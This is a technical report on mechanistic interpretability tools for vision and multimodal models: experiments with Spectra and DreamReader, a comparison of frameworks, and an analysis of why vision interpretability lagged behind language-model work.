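### Counting objects with Qwen3-VL

Neo and colleagues used Spectra to follow up an odd observation from earlier work, in which a logit lens on LLaVA 1.5 had shown number words at background positions in a picture of five green apples. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count the two to nine objects in each of 100 images, and applied the logit lens to every image position at every layer.

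The model's answer appeared as the top word somewhere among the image positions in 95 of the 100 images. That alone is weak evidence, since a number could appear at any of many positions and in any of 36 layers. In 79 of those 95 images, the model's answer was also the number that appeared most often, which is stronger evidence. They describe this as the correct count appearing in the image tokens, but they measured agreement with the model's answer, which may be wrong.

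If the image comes before the question, as in their code example, these numbers can't depend on the question, so Qwen3-VL would be computing something like a count for any image. Running the same images with an unrelated question would confirm this.

Their causal tests are harder to interpret:

- **Zeroing the number positions.** They set the positions where numbers appeared to zero at the language model's input. The average count of such positions fell from 30.8 to 11.8. But they measured only the remaining positions, which by definition had shown no numbers before. The more interesting result is that numbers appeared in about twelve new places. DeepStack would also have put image features back into the zeroed positions, so the ablation was probably incomplete.
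- **Blocking attention.** They stopped the final token from attending to the number positions in all layers. The answer changed in only four of 100 images. Neo and colleagues suggest that the information is redundant. The words of the question could also have read those positions and passed the count on.
- **Patching between images.** They used one pair of photographs, with two and seven children. Replacing all image tokens moved the answer almost fully to the other count in early layers, with less effect from layer 15 onwards. Replacing the text tokens had the opposite pattern.

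The patching result suggests that the count moves from the image positions to the text positions in the model's middle layers, at least for this pair. Replacing only the last 16 or 32 image tokens had almost no effect, which Neo and colleagues take as a sign that the count is spread widely over the image. But those tokens cover the bottom of the picture, so a small group of tokens elsewhere, such as those on the children's faces, could still hold the count.

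The description of the patching score also contains a slip. They say that they divide the difference between the two answers' logits by its value in the unpatched run, with 0 meaning no effect. That division gives 1 for no effect. A score with the stated meaning is

(Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

where Δ is the logit difference in the patched run, the unpatched target run and the source run.

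These experiments were short to write with Spectra. Their weaknesses come from their design rather than the hooks, except with DeepStack, where a library with access to the vision side could also have zeroed the extra mergers.

### DreamReader and models that produce images

Text-to-image models generate images from text. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, a network called a U-Net removes noise from a compressed image over several steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Many of the same interventions apply to the U-Net because, although it isn't a ViT, it has attention layers that take the encoded prompt as input. A researcher has to choose which denoising step to intervene on as well as which layer.

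Prakash and colleagues argue that tools for these models each cover one component, such as the text encoder or the cross-attention heads. Their toolkit, DreamReader, offers access to all four parts: the text encoder, the U-Net, the noisy intermediate image and the decoder. It has four workflows:

1. Localisation changes or removes activations to find which modules and steps affect the image.
2. Steering adds a learned direction to activations to strengthen or weaken a concept.
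3. Stitching trains a small network to translate activations from one module or model to another.
4. The SAE workflow trains sparse autoencoders and edits their features.

In DreamReader, as in pyvene, the user describes an experiment in a configuration file. DreamReader records the model version, random seeds and settings with the results.

One of its steering methods, LoReFT, comes from language models. It changes an activation h to

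h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R defines a few directions in h, and the learned parameters W and b set new values along them, leaving the rest of h unchanged. Prakash and colleagues trained this edit on about 1,000 pairs of prompts with and without spectacles, then applied it to SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator. Editing the U-Net's later "up" blocks worked best for a photo of Jack Sparrow, while editing the early "down" blocks worked for Simba, the cartoon lion.

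They judged success by looking at the pictures, and the reported scores are no substitute. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, which doesn't mention spectacles. For Jack Sparrow, the score fell from 0.32 without steering to 0.25 with the edit that worked best, and it was about 0.33 with two less successful edits. The best edit also changed the images most by the other two measures. A classifier that detects spectacles, run on a few hundred images, would better test whether the method works and what else it alters.

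The other case study translated a steering direction from a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original model. It shows two successful examples, one that changes a man's race and one that makes a child look sad. It doesn't compare the translated direction with one computed directly in the original model, which would show whether the translation is necessary.

The translating network can also be large. In DreamReader's sample code, it maps 59,136 inputs to 8,448 hidden units and then to 16,384 outputs. With a single hidden layer, that is about 638 million weights. Prakash and colleagues describe these results as promising and plan to add VLMs and newer image generators such as Flux.

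### Access by framework and model type

"By path" in the table means that the user has to supply the original module names.

| Framework | Standalone ViT | Vision tower in a VLM | Language model in a VLM | Text-to-image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight | read and edit, by path | read and edit, by path | read and edit, by path; user finds image positions | read and edit, by path |
| pyvene | read and edit, by path | read and edit, by path | named components for some models, otherwise by path | single modules, by path |
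| TransformerLens 3 | some models | from every block to the final output only, depending on the adapter | standard hook names, with fewer attention hooks in some models | no image diffusion models |
| Spectra | no | planned | read and edit in four model families, with image positions | no |
| VLM-Lens | no | read only | read only | no |
| DreamReader | no | planned | planned | read and edit text encoder, U-Net, intermediate image and decoder |

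## How far missing infrastructure explains the lag behind language models

Prisma's developers argued in 2025 that vision work had fallen behind language work partly because researchers lacked accessible software and pretrained weights. Vision researchers got most of these tools later than language researchers. But people write tools for subjects that already interest them, so late tools can be a result of the lag as well as a cause.

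### When each tool appeared

The table compares early public examples of five kinds of tool. Two entries in the language column were not described earlier in this report. Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. The ACDC method searches for a circuit by removing connections between a model's components one at a time and keeping only those whose removal changes the output.

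| Tool | Language models | ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Library with named hook points | TransformerLens, 2022 | Prisma, begun in 2023, announced in March 2024 |
| Small practice models | one-layer and other toy models, 2022 | Prisma's miniature ViTs, March 2024 |
| Dictionaries for many layers of one model | GPT-2 Small, February 2024 | CLIP-Scope, late 2024; Prisma, spring 2025 |
| Automated circuit search | ACDC, 2023 | residual replacement model, 2025 |
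| Shared SAE benchmark | SAEBench, December 2024 | ViSAEBench, 2026 |

The vision tool came later in every row, usually by one to two years. Joseph and Nanda announced Prisma on 13 March 2024, more than a year after language researchers began using TransformerLens. These dates fit the developers' claim, but they would be much the same if vision had attracted fewer people.

Researchers were able to study ViTs without a dedicated library. In 2023, before Prisma's announcement, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt split CLIP's output into contributions from attention heads and image positions, and Vilas and colleagues read class labels from a ViT's inner layers.

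The library did not require a technical breakthrough either. Until Joseph began Prisma in 2023, the main thing missing was probably someone with the time and interest to build it. Around the start of that year, Nanda published a list of about 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. In the part on image models, *200 COP in MI*, Nanda expected that TransformerLens's hook points could be extended to image models "with some work", especially to vision transformers, and invited interested readers to get in touch.

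### Image researchers had good tools first

Missing tools may not fully explain the lag, since the field moved from images to language models even though it already had tools for images. Much of the early circuits work was on InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, and Nanda's list describes the tools its researchers had. The Lucid library produced pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron. OpenAI's Microscope website showed such a picture for every neuron in a range of vision models, and the Weight Explorer displayed the connections between neurons in neighbouring layers.

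In an image model, researchers reverse engineered a circuit of roughly 50,000 parameters that detects curves. They understood it well enough to write the weights by hand, put them into the network, and recover most of the original performance. Nanda cites this work as one of the main reasons to believe that anyone could reverse engineer a neural network at all.

Even so, Nanda recalls that very few people worked on these questions. *200 COP in MI* attributes this to research priorities. Nanda wanted to understand the systems most likely to become as capable as people, and thought language models were far more likely to be at their core. Nanda wrote that most of the field had moved to language models for this reason, and guessed that additional effort should go there too, other things being equal.

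This is one person's account, but that person wrote TransformerLens and later worked with Joseph on Prisma's announcement. It is the best direct evidence that researchers shifted their attention first.

The older tools also became less useful. Lucid ran on the first version of TensorFlow, which Nanda advised readers not to bother learning. Lucent ported it to PyTorch, but Lucid's method was a larger obstacle. The method adjusts an image's pixels until a neuron responds strongly, and a commenter on Nanda's post mentioned that such methods are difficult to extend to transformers. Vision researchers therefore lost many of their tools when they moved from convolutional networks to ViTs, while many of the people who might have rebuilt them were working on text.

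### Scattered models and few dictionaries

ViT code comes from several sources that use different names for the same parts, so an experiment on one model is hard to repeat on another. Language researchers had a similar problem, and Larson recalls that requests kept piling up for models the old TransformerLens didn't support. But much of their research went ahead on a few models, such as GPT-2 Small, so a field can apparently make a lot of progress with good access to one or two models that everyone studies.

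Vision researchers agreed less than language researchers on which models to study. Classifiers, CLIP, DINO and masked autoencoders all have different training objectives, and Joseph and Nanda left open whether these lead to different internal structures. Even if an adapter gives all four the same hook names, a circuit found in one may not be typical of the others.

The shortage of released dictionaries is easier to measure. In mid-2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B model. It includes separate SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, in several widths and sparsity levels. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

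Prisma has about a fifth as many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as Gemma Scope, and the encoders they were trained on are roughly a thirtieth the size of Gemma 2 2B. One pass over ImageNet with a ViT-B/32 produces only 64 million tokens of training data. CLIP-Scope used 1.2 billion tokens per SAE, which is closer to Gemma Scope's scale, but it covers only eight layers.

This difference limits what vision researchers can check. Gemma Scope users can test whether a feature survives at another sparsity level by downloading another set of weights. In vision, the comparison of Prisma's dense SAEs with Li's sparser ones couldn't isolate the effect of sparsity, so the developers' complaint about missing weights is justified on this point.

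The cost of compute does not explain the shortage well, at least for small encoders. One of Prisma's longest documented training runs took about five hours. A university group could have trained a set of SAEs for a ViT-B/32 as soon as the method became popular.

Storage explains even less of the lag. The Gemma Scope team saved about 20 pebibytes of language-model activations, nearly 10,000 times the space needed to store ImageNet activations from all twelve residual-stream layers of a ViT-B/32.

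### Images have no standard vocabulary

A language model's output layer scores each of about 50,000 tokens, so a researcher can turn an internal vector into a list of words. Images have no equivalent vocabulary. Joseph and Nanda give the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and nothing in the model identifies the right description. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a poor substitute for a vocabulary. The emoji lens, for example, labelled an apple "bagel".

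CLIP offers a partial substitute because its text encoder lets researchers compare an internal vector with any phrase. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* covers two methods that use this. TextSpan finds phrases that account for most of the variation in an attention head's output, and SpLiCE describes an image's vector as a sparse combination of concepts. According to the survey, such methods have mostly handled simple properties like colour and location, and it is unclear whether they can capture abstract ones, such as physical laws.

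Better software has helped here. In *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025), a Prisma contributor describes adding a native version of CLIP's text encoder, which lets users compare images and phrases within one library. But no library can determine whether a patch means "wing" or "bird". DINO encoders are trained without captions and have no accompanying text encoder with which to compare images and phrases.

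### Teaching materials and controlled images

Beginners in vision had less to start from. Joseph and Nanda recommended that they first learn language-model interpretability, suggesting the ARENA course, and then work through three Prisma notebooks. Nanda's earlier list had roughly 200 problems, 18 of them about images, and opened with a warning that the image problems were outside Nanda's expertise. A reader asked in the comments which dataset would suit tiny image transformers, since even a common set of cat and dog photographs might be too complex.

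The infrastructure shortage was real, though nobody has shown how many people it deterred. Joseph tried to make up for it with a list of open problems sorted by difficulty, a Discord server and an offer to mentor anyone who worked on one of the problems.

The lack of controlled test images is a more serious gap. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at MIT, Rudman instead attributes the neglect of multimodal models to the lack of an effective way to corrupt images for causal tests. Rudman's answer is NOTICE, a corruption scheme for models that process both images and text.

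Activation patching is harder to control with images than with text. A language researcher can replace "Mary" with "John" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Replacing a cat with a dog in a photograph also changes the outline, the shadows and the number of patches the animal covers. Adding random noise avoids the need for a second photograph, but it can produce an image unlike anything the model saw in training. Nanda had made the same point about testing the curve circuit, where precisely controlled inputs are much harder to create than in text.

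Labels are scarce as well. The survey mentions a need for annotated data in five of the approaches it reviews: linear probes, causal tracing, splitting activations into components, steering vectors and text explanations. ImageNet gives one label per photograph, so a picture of a man eating a burrito is labeled only "burrito". To help with this, Prisma contributor Rob Graham ran SAM, Meta's segmentation model, on ImageNet pictures and published a mask for each object. Yash Vadi trained small transformers on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes whose position, size and rotation are known exactly.

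Whether the lack of masks and matched image pairs counts as missing infrastructure depends on how broadly one defines infrastructure. They are shared resources, like dictionaries, but hook points can't supply them. Huang and Chang had to generate their own pictures of squares and rectangles even though they had Prisma. For causal work on ViTs, this gap seems to be a bigger methodological problem than the lack of a library.

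### Whether Prisma was the only vision toolkit

The developers also wrote in 2025 that no other toolkit was specific to vision. That was true of libraries for caching and patching a ViT's activations, but not of libraries for training dictionaries. The OSU NLP Group describes saev as a package for training SAEs on vision transformers, and its preprint appeared about two months before Prisma's paper. saev descends from Hugo Fry's code, which dates from 2024.

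Overcomplete is a less clear case. Thomas Fel developed it for studying vision models, but it accepts activations of any kind and leaves the user to collect them.

Prisma was therefore the only one of the three to cover most of the workflow, from loading a ViT to editing it with a trained SAE. Prakash and colleagues gave a fairer description a year later, calling vision and multimodal toolkits newer and less unified than those for language.

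### Who maintains the libraries

Prisma started with a small team. The notes for version 0.1.0, reproduced in Safety CLI's *vit prisma*, list five first-time contributors, including Joseph, Vadi and Praneet Suresh. The 2025 paper had ten authors. In January 2025, the contributor who added the text encoder was also improving SAE evaluation and support for more models, and using Prisma for research on adversarial attacks.

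Most of the visible activity on the project's dictionaries was in the first half of 2025. Hugging Face shows a burst of uploads in March. Three other dictionaries listed by Prisma-Multimodal were last updated in April, May and June, and a November copy of the list shows no later changes. Finished weights rarely need updates, so this is little evidence of whether the code is being maintained. A better reason for concern is that Joseph now works on video world models at Meta and has to balance Prisma with that job.

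saev appears to depend heavily on one developer. The description of version 0.1.0 is in the first person, links to a log of the developer's own reasoning, and promises support for only one way of installing the package. The group has since rewritten much of the manual, but the warning about faulty normalisation is still there.

TransformerLens, a language-model library, has had the same problem. Its previous maintainer, Bryce Meyer, needed to step back while version 3 was unfinished. Larson, who knew Meyer from an earlier job and had begun contributing only in autumn 2025, took over in February 2026. Version 3 was released two months later.

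Any library can lose its main developer, but a widely used one has more users who might take over. Prisma and saev have fewer, so besides being affected by the available tools, the size of the vision community also affects whether those tools are maintained.

### The 2024 debate over priorities

Joseph and Nanda's announcement called work on kinds of data other than language "crucial" for safety. One commenter on their post agreed that it was a reasonable way to diversify research but objected to "crucial", arguing that mechanistic interpretability hadn't yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared the argument to planning fusion power plants for many countries before anyone had built one that worked, and saw no reason why methods that succeeded on language would fail on images.

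The commenter wanted interpretability methods to beat existing methods at a specific task, even if only in a test setting, and said that mechanistic work almost never did. On this view, better vision tools wouldn't have removed the main obstacle.

A supporter of the project replied that the aim was to understand models, not to set records. The supporter said research had already explained in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The first commenter doubted this. Another participant agreed that in-context learning was still confusing, but said that attention heads that continue repeated patterns seemed to explain much of it.

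Another commenter defended image work on the grounds that its lessons might transfer. Image models are much smaller than comparably impressive language models, so there is less to interpret. For some image models, the right output is also known exactly, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word in a sentence. An image autoencoder should return its input, and a network that stores a three-dimensional scene should produce the same images as the software that rendered it.

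The same commenter suspected that language makes interpretability look easier than it is. Researchers tend to pick a concept that already has a name and then search for its circuit, but models may rely on useful concepts that have no name. People have fewer ready-made categories for images, so working with images would force researchers to learn how to handle unnamed concepts.

Joseph went further and suggested that language might be the special case. People have already divided the world into words, so a text model starts from categories that suit people, whereas DINO learns without captions and might divide the world differently. Joseph called these ideas intuitions that were not yet formalised. Joseph also largely accepted the first commenter's criticism and said it might change how the project was presented.

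Later evidence partly supports both sides. Kim and colleagues used circuits to correct a ViT that treated graffiti as evidence of a freight car. This is the kind of practical task the first commenter had asked for, but an existing method did slightly better.

Code has also moved from image research to language research. Interpreto, a language library, took most of its concept-learning methods from Overcomplete. The commenter, however, had hoped for new ideas about what a concept is. The clearest example of ideas transferring this way is still the early work on InceptionV1, which persuaded Nanda and others to try the same approach on transformers.

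Joseph returned to the question of priorities later in 2024 in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, a post for readers close to Meta's research lab, and opposed putting language models ahead of other kinds of model. Joseph describes circuit analysis as one of three approaches, alongside methods that use a shared space for text and images and methods that generate captions. Some of the apparent lag may therefore come from counting only the kind of work that language researchers do.

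### What had changed by 2026

Access to models has improved the most. TransformerBridge can load some standalone ViTs, Spectra finds an image's position inside a language model's input, and AI-written adapters have made new architectures much easier to support. Gohil and colleagues' 60 SAEs let researchers compare five encoders trained on the same images, which Prisma's separate releases did not.

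Still, no vision release covers a single model as thoroughly as Gemma Scope does, and Google DeepMind widened the gap in December 2025 by releasing a second suite, for Gemma 3. Prakash and colleagues found no dedicated library for training SAEs on text-to-image models, although their DreamReader now includes a workflow for it.

Most tools also offer too little support for studying vision encoders inside larger models. Rudman reports that these encoders place shapes with different geometry in the same region of their representation space, and that current models score close to zero when asked to count the sides of abstract shapes. Spectra has no hooks in the encoder, so its users can study how the language model handles the encoder's output vectors but not where the encoder stops distinguishing the shapes.
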